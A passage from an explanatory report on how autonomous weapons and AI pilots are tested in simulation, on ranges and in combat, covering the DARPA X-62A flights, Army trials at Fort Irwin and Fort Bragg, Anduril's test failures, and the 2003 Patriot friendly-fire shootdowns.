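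With ten factors instead of one, halving no longer works. The program can fit a surrogate model, a quick statistical approximation of the full simulation, to the results so far. It then chooses its next runs where the surrogate predicts a narrow pass or where the predictions are least certain. This assumes that results change fairly smoothly from one condition to the next. But a neural network can fail at an isolated point far from any boundary, so it is sensible to keep choosing some runs at random.

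Testers can also search for dangerous opponents. Pope and colleagues trained their AI pilot against thirty different opponents and against itself, and had it fight most often against those it found hardest to beat. If one opponent often forced the pilot below the minimum altitude, the team would know that it needed better low-level tactics. They did this to train the pilot, but a tester could use the same method to find the enemy tactics that a finished weapon handles worst.

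As with combinatorial tests, the share of runs that fail in a search is not the failure rate in service. Some failures will also come from faults in the simulator, such as fog that turns solid black, because a program that looks for extreme results finds these as readily as real weaknesses in the drone. Engineers therefore have to examine each failure before they change the weapon.

### AI pilots in the simulator and in the air

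The fullest public record of software moving from a simulator to an aircraft comes from Air Combat Evolution, a programme that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA began in 2019. In its first public test, the AlphaDogfight Trials, AI pilots from eight teams flew simulated F-16s against one another at close range. In August 2020 the winner defeated an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator, as DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports. The runner-up, built by Pope and colleagues, also beat a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course, five fights to none.

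The simulator modelled the flight of an F-16 in detail and simplified almost everything else. An AI pilot scored by pointing its nose almost exactly at an opponent between 500 and 3,000 feet away, and it lost if it flew below 1,000 feet. It always received the exact position, speed and attitude of both aircraft, so the trials tested how well the software decided and acted but hardly tested how well it could observe. The developers also had not yet trained it to follow safety rules, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the jet, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024).

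The next step was a real aircraft, the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School has modified so that software can fly it. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot, teams had to work through software-in-the-loop and hardware-in-the-loop simulation before they flew. In December 2022 four organisations flew their AI pilots on the X-62A, using simulated weapons against simulated opponents. DARPA's programme manager reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", without describing them. The programme had planned to fly smaller aircraft first, and skipping that stage saved a year or more.

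In September 2023 the X-62A spent two weeks fighting a crewed F-16. The testers began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft passed within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles an hour. Officials have declined to say how often the AI won. They said the purpose was to show that they could test such software safely.

The programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Over those flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that the teams also flew several AI pilots, which engineers could swap in minutes. Such rapid changes are useful in research, but they mean that no single version flew all 21 flights. Even if one had, 21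 flights without a failure would rule out only failure rates above 13% at 95% confidence.

Two pilots sat in the X-62A to monitor it and switch between AI pilots. They could disconnect the AI without relying on its software, and Defense News reports that they never had to take over. Kohler's official account says only that they did not use the safety switch during the dogfights. This is good evidence that the AI did nothing they considered immediately dangerous. But a crew ready to intervene can also make a test safer than real use would be, and lets testers try riskier manoeuvres.

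The clearest public example of AI behavior that failed to transfer from simulation to live flight comes from Shield AI, one of the contractors. In the company's *Autonomy for the World*, one of its lead engineers writes that its AI pilots trained in millions of simulated dogfights a day. To qualify for live flight, an AI pilot was expected to win more than 90% of the simulated fights it started with an advantage and lose fewer than 10% of those it started on the defensive. In early flights, however, the test pilots found that the AI closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied its closing speed to its distance from the target, and the engineers built this limit into the training. Shield AI reports that precision and safety improved immediately.

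The simulated scores apparently did not reveal this, perhaps because overtaking a simulated opponent frightens nobody and carries little penalty if the AI has already scored. Experienced pilots were needed to recognise that the manoeuvre was a problem.

The safety rules also limited what the flights could validate. Shield AI reports that the aircraft had to stay above 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet apart, whereas the simulated fights of 2020 had allowed altitudes down to 1,000 feet and rewarded gunshots from as close as 500 feet. The flights therefore provided no live data on the lowest and closest fights, which are among the most dangerous. According to the test pilot's 2025 paper, the X-62A's combat work also lacked real sensors, contested environments and uncooperative adversaries.

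The Air Force has since filled part of the sensor gap. In the Have Heat campaign, AI software flew the X-62A on 27 interceptions over eight flights, using a live infrared sensor to find its target, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors*. The Have Remy project tested whether AI pilots trained in simulation could evade missiles in flight. Aerospace America reports that team members agreed their method had carried the training over to real flight. Lockheed Martin says its engineers tested software updates within hours and sent them to the aircraft in the field (quoted in The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026)). These are the developers' own assessments. A few hours is enough time to run many thousands of simulated flights, but not to check them against a new real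 flight.

### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The Air Force is now testing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that accompany crewed fighters. It describes them as semi-autonomous and wants 500 ready for combat by 2032. Losey (2025) reported in *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests* that General Atomics first flew its YFQ-42A in August 2025 and that Anduril's YFQ-44A followed that autumn.

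Early flights tested whether different companies' software would work with the aircraft. A YFQ-42A flew for more than four hours with Collins Aerospace software while an operator on the ground sent it mission-level commands (Taylor, *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software*). The YFQ-44A switched between two companies' software during a single flight (Shephard Media, *Anduril marks new milestones with YFQ-44A flight tests*). Switching is convenient for the buyer but gives testers more work, because results with one company's software are weak evidence of how the other's will perform.

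On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. In Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, the company's president said the autopilot was a new, high-performance design for this prototype. On 21 May the company announced that flights had resumed with corrected software.

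The error concerned two quantities that engineers have calculated since the earliest aircraft, not an AI's judgment of a target, which is what people usually worry about. A simulator can catch such an error if it varies the aircraft's true weight independently of the figure the autopilot uses. If the simulator and the autopilot both use the same wrong entry, the simulated aircraft will take off normally every time. The published explanation leaves open whether the company's simulations did either.

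The Air Force awarded production contracts to both companies in June. In July, the YFQ-44A fired its missile at the digital target. It had already flown with inert weapons, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported in February. A person kept authority over weapons release throughout. These flights therefore tested flying, teamwork and weapons release, but they are only indirect evidence about an aircraft that would choose its own targets.

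The trials have since come closer to combat conditions. In September the YFQ-42A, which the Air Force now calls the FQ-42A, flew with crewed fighters, but tests of real teamwork were still to come (Trevithick (2026), in *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*). In October an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A broad tactical instructions, and its software worked out how to follow them in simulated combat tasks (ExecutiveGov, *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*). Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A also made its first fully autonomous flight, according to Stassis (2026), in *Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*.

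Almost all of this information comes from announcements by the Air Force and the manufacturers. The announcements describe what the aircraft achieved, but to judge the tests, an outsider would also need to know how many times the testers tried each task, how often the attempts failed and how closely the simulators had predicted the results.

### What a million simulated trials are worth

Advocates of simulation point out that it can run far more trials than any test range. Shield AI claims to simulate several million dogfights a day. If each lasts five minutes, a million of them amount to nine and a half years of continuous flying. The Department of Defense writes in a guidebook that simulation offers "a solution to address all operational conditions and edge cases". But in the same guidebook it warns against relying too much on simulated results and tells testers not to treat simulation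 as a replacement for live trials.

A million simulated trials all repeat the same modelling assumptions, so they are a million independent tests of a drone only if the simulator is right. Suppose the drone makes no wrong attack in a million runs in simulated fog, but the testers think there is a 5% chance that the simulated fog is badly unrealistic. If it is, the drone would attack the wrong object in one of every 10 attacks in real fog; otherwise, its failure rate is practically zero. The chance of a wrong attack in real fog is then 0.05 × 0.1, or one in 200. Another million runs would not change this estimate, because they would use the same simulated fog.

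Twenty real flights in fog without a wrong attack would reduce the testers' doubt about the simulator from 5% to about 0.6%, and the estimated chance of a wrong attack to about one in 1,600. Both the 5% and the one in 10 are guesses, but the example shows why a few well-chosen flights can be worth more than a very large number of additional simulated runs, even though twenty flights alone would prove very little.

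The million runs still have value despite the critics' argument. Without them, the testers would not know that the drone copes with fog even in principle, or which kinds of fog to look for on the range. The X-62A programme supports both sides. Software that had learned mostly in simulation flew a real fighter close to another one without the safety pilots having to intervene, but within a few flights those pilots noticed a fault that an enormous number of simulated fights had apparently not revealed.

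A second simulator, built by a different team, would test the first one's assumptions better than more runs would. The two teams might still make the same mistake if they relied on the same intelligence reports about the enemy. Testers can compare simulated fog with real fog, but they usually can't get the enemy's newest jammer to check the simulated jamming.

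## Live trials on ranges and with troops

Live trials expose a system to real fog, dust on the lens, tired soldiers and hills that block the radio, so they can reveal faults that nobody thought to put in a simulator. But testers get far fewer attempts than in simulation, cannot choose the weather and have to avoid hurting anyone, which rules out some of the conditions they most want to try.

### How testers plan and run a trial

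Testers begin with a question they can answer with a series of flights, such as "If an operator sends the desert drone to attack tanks of one model in morning fog, does it attack anything else in more than one flight in 20?" The question "Is the drone safe?" is too vague because it leaves out the operator's order, the conditions and the limit on failures.

Testers then decide how to handle each factor in the operating environment. They vary some, such as the camera angle and the number of tractors near the tanks, and hold others constant, such as the software version. They can only measure others, such as wind and temperature. The Department of Defense also wants operational test plans to prioritize cases where the surroundings may push a system outside its expected limits.

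The order of the flights matters too. If the testers fly without jamming every morning and with jamming every afternoon, they can't tell whether the jammer or the afternoon heat caused the extra failures. They can avoid this by choosing the order at random.

To score a flight, testers have to know where everything really was. They put satellite-navigation trackers on the vehicles, film the area and record what the drone's software detected and decided. The clocks on all this equipment have to agree. A lorry at 54 km/h covers 15 metres in a second, so if two clocks differ by one second, the lorry's recorded position may be wrong by more than its own length.

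Safety precautions restrict the trial further. A drone that flies at 150 km/h can travel 25 km in ten minutes. If it might fail to follow its instructions, testers need either 25 km of empty land in every direction or a device that can bring it down without relying on its own software. They will usually also fit an inert warhead and keep people away from the targets. These precautions prevent a mistaken attack from harming anyone, but they also mean the trial doesn't test how the drone searches an area where people are living and working.

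Other soldiers play the enemy. In a scripted trial they drive the same route each time, which makes the flights easy to compare. In free play they try to win and may discover tricks that the planners missed, but each flight is different, so they are harder to compare. It makes sense to begin with scripted flights and move on to free play once the drone behaves predictably.

Testers should write the scoring rules before the first flight, including the grounds for discarding a flight. If a mock-up falls over before the drone arrives, discarding the flight is reasonable. But suppose 3 of 30 flights end in a wrong attack, and a committee later discards two of them because the operator pressed the wrong button. The failure rate falls from 10% to 3.6%. Under the American directive, human error is a cause of failure, so those two flights should count.

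Finally, the testers decide in advance when to stop. They may suspend flights because of danger, for example if the drone leaves its assigned area. In a sequential test, they also review the results after every flight and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough to pass or fail the drone. Suppose they want to pass a drone that makes a wrong attack in 1% of flights and fail one that does so in 5%, with at most about a 5% chance of failing the first or passing the second. They can pass the drone after 72 flights without a wrong attack, or after 111 correct flights and one with a wrong attack. They fail it if there are wrong attacks in two of the first eight flights or three of the first 48.

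A fixed test requiring 59 error-free flights would also rule out a 5% error rate, but the better drone would have only a 55% chance of passing. The sequential test is fairer to the manufacturer and sometimes quicker for the Army, though nobody can predict how many days on the range it will take.

The Department of Defense requires operational testers to define what makes a test adequate. Its examples concern the variety of the test data rather than the number of flights, so each programme has to decide for itself when to stop testing.

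### Demonstrations, developmental tests and operational tests

The same drone can fly over the same range on three different days and produce three different kinds of evidence.

| | Manufacturer's demonstration | Developmental test | Operational test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To interest a buyer | To find faults and check the specification | To learn whether typical users can carry out their mission |
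| Operators | The company's best | Engineers and specialist testers | Ordinary soldiers |
| Conditions | Ones that suit the system | A few factors at a time, up to the system's limits and beyond | As realistic as possible, with an opposing force |
| After a failure | The company tries again | Engineers find the cause, repair it and repeat the test | Testers record it and carry on unless it is dangerous |
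| What a good result supports | The system can work | The system meets its specification in these conditions | The system works about this often for users like these |

A demonstration is weak evidence because the audience rarely knows how many attempts preceded it. If a drone succeeds in only 40% of flights, a company that films five flights has a 92% chance of recording at least one success.

Armed forces hold demonstrations as well. DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) describes two soldiers flying a small drone for visitors to an exercise. The drone stayed up for exactly two minutes and went a few hundred yards, and some of the soldiers clapped. The reporter learned much more from interviewing the soldiers, who had spent days carrying the equipment up hills.

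The cause of a crash is also easier to find in a developmental test than in an operational one. If the desert drone crashes in a developmental test, the engineers who built it are nearby and only one or two things have changed since the last flight. An operational test gives a better estimate of how often the drone will crash in service, but a crash could be due to the heat, the wind, the enemy's jammer or a soldier who had one afternoon of training.

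### Can the operator predict, notice and stop?

An operational test of an autonomous weapon also tests the people who use it. The Department of Defense wants to know how well users can predict and interpret what a system does, including when it leaves its expected limits, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. It also calls for measurements of operators' thinking and physical state, so testers might track where an operator looks or record their heart rate.

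Testers can fairly easily measure how well an operator predicts a drone's behaviour. They blank the display at random moments and ask the operator what the drone will do next. If the drone can only turn left or right, an operator who correctly predicts 22 turns out of 40 is doing little better than guessing. An operator who cannot predict what the drone normally does will also struggle to notice when it behaves abnormally.

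Testers can check whether operators notice errors by introducing some without warning, for instance by making a drone with an inert warhead lock on to a tractor. The results will probably overstate how well operators would notice real errors, because someone who has already seen three that morning will be watching for a fourth. In service, an operator may see none for months and then have to notice the first at the end of a night shift.

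Whether an operator can stop the weapon depends partly on how much time there is. Suppose the drone locks on to a bus 1 km away and dives at 50 metres a second, so it will hit the bus in 20 seconds. On average, the picture takes one second to reach the operator, who needs eight seconds to notice the mistake and five to decide. The command takes another second to arrive, and the drone needs three seconds to pull up. The total is 18 seconds, which leaves an average margin of two seconds. If the total follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of four seconds, the operator will still be too late about 31% of the time. Testers would therefore be misled if they looked only at the average, as they would be with simulated results.

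Equipment delays can make supervision useless. One soldier told DefenseScoop that his drone had a 30-second buffer. Its manufacturer, Teledyne FLIR, called the report "suspect" and asked what had gone wrong with his set-up. With a 30-second delay, the drone in the example would hit the bus before the operator saw the dive begin. A trial should settle such a dispute by measuring the delay.

Even a prompt command to stop is not always safe. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a software fault had stalled an autonomous boat during a US Navy test off California the month before. While officials were trying to fix it, another boat hit its side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. A stopped boat may be harmless in open water, but among fast boats it is an obstacle, so the others have to detect it or someone has to stop them too.

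A few weeks earlier, during a separate test, another autonomous boat suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain fell into the water. Rescuers got him out, and he declined medical attention.

One anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures and human error had combined in both accidents. The causes included breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside. The Navy and both boatbuilders, Saronic and BlackSea, declined to comment. Tests of the separate parts could easily miss this kind of fault, because the boat may carry out every command it receives and the software may send sensible commands while the two systems hold conflicting information about who is in control.

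After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, a supplier of the autonomy software. L3Harris says it stands behind its product, and the public account does not establish that its software caused either accident.

### Fort Irwin, July 2026

The Army's largest recent live trial was Project Convergence-Capstone 6, which ran from 20 to 29 July 2026 at Fort Irwin, in California's Mojave Desert. Nearly 10,000 troops from the United States and four allied countries tried more than 90 technologies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*. The most important was Next Generation Command and Control, a network that combines data from many sources for commanders. The 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, or Blackhorse, which is based at Fort Irwin to play the enemy, represented China's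 army, according to Sky News Arabia's *تدريبات في الصحراء تكشف نقاط ضعف الأسلحة الأميركية الحديثة*.

The Army expected the heat. Lieutenant General Michael McCurry, one of the exercise's senior commanders, told Breaking Defense (2026) beforehand that the site had just reached 106 °F (41 °C) and that the Army wanted to see how the network would perform in such heat. The temperature approached 110 °F during the exercise.

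凤凰网's *奔向AI战争的美军，掉线了？* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of an October report in the Wall Street Journal, says that servers overheated and batteries went flat and would not recharge. Sergeant Ramontez Bennett was flying a drone made by the defence company Anduril that was supposed to stay in the air, but the sun forced it to land. He said a gust of wind could drive it into a hillside, and it lost its signal behind high peaks.

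Bennett had already told DefenseScoop that this drone, the Bolt-M, overheated if it hovered for long while searching for targets. Anduril had given the soldiers a "cheat sheet" for such cases. The Bolt-M carries a warhead and destroys itself in the attack. Its advertised range is more than 12 miles, but Bennett had flown it less than half that far. This was partly because the drones had to share airspace with other aircraft, so the soldiers chose many short flights over a few long ones.

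Anduril acknowledged the overheating and said it was changing procedures, software and cooling. It also said the drone had already been tested in hot and cold conditions, according to 凤凰网. The company may well have tested it properly by the usual methods. A drone that works in a hot chamber may still fail after an hour on a rock in direct sun, or while hovering, when it gets less cooling air than in forward flight. The published accounts do not describe how Anduril ran the earlier tests, so this is only a possible explanation.

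The network had similar trouble. Breaking Defense's *Wet tees on Starlink* (2026) reports that some terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, overheated and carried less data, and that soldiers cooled them with wet T-shirts. Brigadier General Shane Taylor, who manages the Army's command networks, said it was worth looking for such remedies before the Army spends "quadruple the cost" on special equipment.

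That is a reasonable way to save money, and a trial is the right place to find the remedy. But the trial shows only that the terminal works when a soldier is there with a T-shirt and a supply of cold water. The Army should test it again under those conditions, preferably with troops who have been short of water for two days.

Other equipment did better. A water-cooled drone worked day and night. The scouts flying one small model had no crashes at Fort Irwin after they began using an antenna on a tripod. A lieutenant with only one armoured vehicle left hid his team in a corner of the valley and used a drone to destroy passing enemy vehicles in simulated attacks. The commander of the 4th Infantry Division, which supplied most of the troops, called the network functional but not optimised and said it had improved considerably since earlier tests, according to Interia's *Wojna przyszłości miała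 wyglądać inaczej. Test armii USA ujawnił problemy*.

The causes of the failures are harder to establish. The division kept company staff out of the training area so that soldiers would have to manage on their own. This made the trial more realistic, but nobody who knew the drones well was there to see what went wrong. Teledyne says it had very little time to train the operators and that operator error may have caused some of the problems.

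Another drone, made by Theiss UAV Solutions, took ten minutes to launch even after its batteries had finally charged. Ukrainian soldiers can launch a drone of similar size in less than a minute. The company's founder told the Wall Street Journal that three minutes is normal. He said the delay might have come from untrained soldiers, another company's faulty radio part, or old batteries, since the drones were more than three years old. Any of these explanations could be right. An army that goes to war with old drones and hurried training will have the same delay whichever is right, but someone has to find the cause to shorten it.

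The Army Test and Evaluation Command tries to do this by comparing soldiers' complaints with data that the equipment records automatically. At Fort Irwin, however, it concentrated on the command network. Observers also collected the soldiers' comments on the drones, but in several of these accounts, the soldiers and the companies disagreed. Anduril said its drone was connected to the network, but none of the soldiers DefenseScoop interviewed said theirs was.

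The exercise supplied less evidence about the safety of autonomous weapons than its size suggests. The military required a person to take part in every AI-enabled decision that the Bolt-M made. Soldiers mostly identified targets by looking at the video. According to 凤凰网, they flew the drones without full autonomy or AI help, though DefenseScoop mentions that some drones could track a target or return by themselves after losing their connection. An Army spokesperson said the aim was to let particular units try drones, not to fill the sky with autonomous weapons. The exercise therefore revealed a lot about heat, batteries and radios but hardly anything about how often software would choose the wrong target.

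It also exposed the difficulty of trying many machines at once. A group of five small drones had to turn back because three helicopters had entered the same airspace, carrying senior officers who had come to see the technology. DroneXL (2026) reports that in an earlier exercise at Fort Irwin, a battalion commander in the 82nd Airborne Division wanted 42 drones in the air at once but got four. Those four helped find the targets for 44% of the 2,692 mortar rounds in eight days of simulated combat. But four drones form only 6 pairs that could collide or jam each other's radios, compared with 861 pairs for 42 drones.

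### Anduril and the value of failure

Anduril had faced criticism over its tests before Fort Irwin. Reuters and the Wall Street Journal published reports in November 2025, with the Journal's headlined *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’*. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* summarises the incidents. In May 2025, more than a dozen drone boats using the company's Lattice software automatically went idle because they had not followed their instructions. In August, a mechanical fault damaged the engine of an uncrewed fighter before a planned flight, and an interceptor drone crashed and started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. In November, Altius drones crashed twice during Air Force tests.

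The headline comes from Anduril's reply, which said "We do fail… a lot" and explained that the company moves fast, tests constantly and improves its designs after each failure (quoted at length in Sherwood News). Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* reports that the company also said the incidents were a small part of the thousands of tests it runs every year. Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Semafor that companies that disrupt an industry should expect others to "look for ways to knock you down".

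Anduril is right about developmental tests. Engineers learn a drone's limits by pushing it until it fails, and a company that reports no failures may have tried only easy conditions. The press reports also don't give a failure rate, because reporters hear about crashes and fires but rarely about uneventful flights. An older company's failures may attract less attention.

But Anduril hasn't published a failure rate either. DroneXL (2025) notes that the company's spokesperson said the Altius had logged more than 2,000 hours in tests and deployments but gave no details of its success rate. If the two crashes in November were the only ones in 2,000 hours, the best estimate would be one crash per 1,000 hours, and a rate as high as one per 320 hours would still be possible at 95% confidence. Outsiders can't tell whether there were other crashes, which would make the rate worse.

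Where a failure happens also matters. If a drone boat stops responding on a private lake, the engineers lose an afternoon and learn something, but if a dozen do so during a Navy exercise, other vessels have to avoid them. Going idle may have been a sensible safeguard, since a stopped boat is usually less dangerous than one that continues on the wrong course. Still, the company should ideally have learned before the exercise that its boats might all stop together.

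Failures improve a weapon only if someone records the conditions and the software version, finds the cause, fixes it and repeats the test. A buyer should ask for the complete list of tests, including routine ones, and for the results of the flights made after each fix. If Anduril tests as often as it says it does, it should have many test records and post-fix results.

### Fort Bragg and Fort Benning

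In August 2026, the Army held trials at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, on clearing a path through mines and other obstacles while under attack, one of the most dangerous jobs in land warfare. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that soldiers used autonomous trucks, mine detectors, robotic breaching equipment, groups of drones and defences against enemy drones for this task.

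Testing these machines together can reveal faults that separate tests would miss. An autonomous truck that is working as designed may still drive over a mine that the mine detector failed to find. The counter-drone gun must not fire on a friendly drone flying back across the gap.

An Axios reporter watched a shotgun turret on a pickup truck destroy two targets as they flew over (*At Fort Bragg, a jam session for a "new era of warfare"*, 2026). Two hits in two attempts are compatible with a miss rate of up to 78%, at 95% confidence. A person also had to authorise the turret's shots, so the hits are not evidence that it could choose its own targets safely.

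At Fort Bragg, unlike at Fort Irwin, contractors worked alongside the soldiers and both groups collected feedback for future designs. In that respect it was closer to a developmental test. Neither account includes success rates. In July, the month before these trials, the Army chose four companies to build prototypes of an autonomous breaching system, and it plans an assessment in early 2027.

Competitions are another form of live trial. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme, which is meant to supply the armed forces with large numbers of cheap drones, held one at Fort Benning, Georgia, in 2026. The U.S. Army's *Media Roundtable with Col. Nicholas Ryan* describes another, the Army's Best Drone Warfighter Competition, in which soldiers demonstrate their skills.

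A competition gives every company the same course and the same judges, so its results are easier to compare than the companies' own demonstrations. But the ranking doesn't show whether the best drone is good enough. It is also uncertain if each drone makes only a few flights. If one drone hits its target in 80% of flights and another in 70%, and each flies 20 times, the worse drone has about an 18% chance of scoring more hits. If points depend on speed and hits, companies have little reason to spend money on making a drone recognise a bus, unless the judges put a bus on the course and deduct points for hitting it.

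### What a range cannot reproduce

The largest gap in live trials is probably civilian life. The Fort Irwin exercise ended with an attack before dawn on Razish, a mock town left over from training for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Soldiers moved from building to building, firing blanks. An army can put actors and parked cars in such a town, but a real town has thousands of people doing unscripted things, such as loading a long pipe on to a truck or burning rubbish beside a road. It also has delivery vans, phones and radio transmitters. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, considers it critical that tests imitate neutral radio signals as well as the enemy's.

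Strong jamming is also difficult to test because it spreads beyond the range. A powerful satellite-navigation jammer could affect nearby airliners and ambulances. DOT&E complains that testers cannot jam and spoof satellite navigation often enough, or on several ranges at once, partly because of civil aviation rules. Most of its imitation enemy radars copy only the signals a real radar sends out. They lack the processing a modern radar uses to resist jamming, so a jammer that defeats the imitation may fail against the real one.

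Blackhorse did use jammers at Fort Irwin. Soldiers said their video became "wonky" until they flew their drones higher, out of the jammers' reach. But against a real enemy, a higher drone may also be easier to see and shoot down, and the enemy may have a more powerful jammer. *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026) reports that the Army added simulated units to the exercise and wants to simulate more of the effects of electronic attack next time. Simulated jamming can disrupt a network without disturbing airliners, but whoever designs the simulation must know what real jamming does.

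Safety rules also keep many tests from including the last seconds of an attack. DOT&E reports that the Navy normally sets test torpedoes to pass above or below the target submarine, so it can't evaluate the final approach and impact. Targets that imitate anti-ship missiles are not allowed to fly straight at a crewed ship. For close-range tests the Navy uses an old destroyer that it operates by remote control, but DOT&E reported around the end of 2024 that shipyard delays threatened to make it unavailable. Testers would have the same problem with the desert drone, because it decides to abandon an attack on a bus full of people in the last seconds, when using real passengers would be most dangerous.

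Targets are scarce too. Some tests of air-launched missiles may include few or no full-size targets. The Navy has no mobile target that accurately represents a diesel-electric submarine, and its torpedo tests use American decoys that work differently from foreign ones. Before the Pentagon cut DOT&E's staff, the office called for more instruments, wider networks and more people who can analyse data for testing AI and autonomy, because testers have to cover a larger range of conditions.

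A single range also has only one climate at a time. In July, Fort Irwin has heat, dust and steep ridges, but no salt spray, jungle or freezing rain. Soldiers who had practised on the plains of Colorado found that the ridges there cut their radio links. A sergeant major of the 25th Infantry Division said that some drones tested elsewhere did not last in Hawaii's heat and salty air, according to Briefly's *US Army soldiers put drones to the test in the Pacific*. The Army would have had to also test the drones in Hawaii, or somewhere like it, to discover this before buying them.

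An opposing force can imitate an enemy's tactics, but it has less to lose and less time to prepare. Blackhorse had ten days against the visiting division, whereas an enemy at war can capture a drone, take it apart and spend months on a decoy that fools its software. Experience also matters. Ukrainian drone pilots defeated an American armoured brigade in an exercise in Germany earlier in 2026, 凤凰网 reports, so testers would probably learn more by inviting such pilots to play the enemy more often. The pilots could also explain afterwards how they had won.

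## What deployed weapons have shown

Combat involves conditions that a test range lacks, including crowded skies, exhausted crews and a determined enemy, so accidents in service can reveal faults that earlier tests missed. But in the best-documented case, the American Patriot system in Iraq in 2003, testers had already found one of the main faults and nobody had fully repaired it.

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a van from which a small crew controls them. ARI's policy paper *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) includes the Patriot among the older weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves under defined conditions. The Patriot fires only if an operator approves in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it (Hawley, *Patriot Wars*, 2017). Hawley is a US Army psychologist who has worked on Patriot and similar systems for more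 than 35 years.

### The British Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both men on board. The pilot had just begun to descend, and the aircraft was at about 18,000 feet. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

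The Patriot's computer recognised missiles by how they flew and by other signs, including the lack of a reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. Friendly aircraft carry a transponder that automatically answers this radio signal from the ground. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile was flying straight at them. They sent the IFF signal, received no answer and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. FlightGlobal reports that the operators were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks at the time.

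The inquiry found eight contributory factors. One was that the computer defined anti-radiation missiles very broadly, because engineers had based the definition on the many types available worldwide. A Tornado descending towards its base fitted that definition. The inquiry thought it should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

The Tornado's transponder also had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Ground crew had checked it before the engines started, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the whole mission. A simpler, unencrypted IFF code might still have identified the aircraft, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring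 battery's radio. (The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was on its own.)

Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats rather than Iraqi ones and did not focus on recognising false alarms. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

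Sources disagree about how long the crew could have waited. The Ministry of Defence says they had about one minute to decide, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than 10 seconds. The two estimates may start from different moments. In a minute, the crew might have asked the neighbouring battery what it could see, but in 10 seconds they could do little except accept or reject the computer's answer.

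US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the transponder and found no negligence by the crew, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). For a tester, the transponder alone doesn't explain enough, because the accident involved at least four conditions at once: a silent transponder, missing backup codes, a descent towards the battery and poor communications. Combinatorial testing could cover every combination of any four such yes-or-no conditions in as few as 16 runs, or somewhat more if there are many other factors. But it would have helped only if testers had listed "backup codes not loaded" as a factor.

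### The US Navy F/A-18

Two days after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy's and fired at it, but no one was hurt.

Commanders had meanwhile decided to require a second check before any Patriot fired, so they told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, under this arrangement, a Patriot shot down a Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

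The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account of the shootdown. One battery reported the jet as an Iraqi missile, and the command centre designated its path a missile track. A second battery then made the same mistake and concluded the missile was coming towards it. The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command did not explain how anyone could confuse a jet with a much faster missile.

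According to Hawley, radar interference had produced a false track, and there was no missile. The officer in charge at the command centre ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But they were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker near where the ballistic missile should have been, and found the F/A-18.

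Both accounts include the false identification, but they differ on who decided to fire. According to Central Command, people ordered a launch because they were wrong about the target. According to Hawley, the machine fired in response to an order that nobody meant as an order to fire. Hawley had read the classified investigations, but he had also warned the Army about automatic mode for years and might be inclined to see the accident as proof that he was right.

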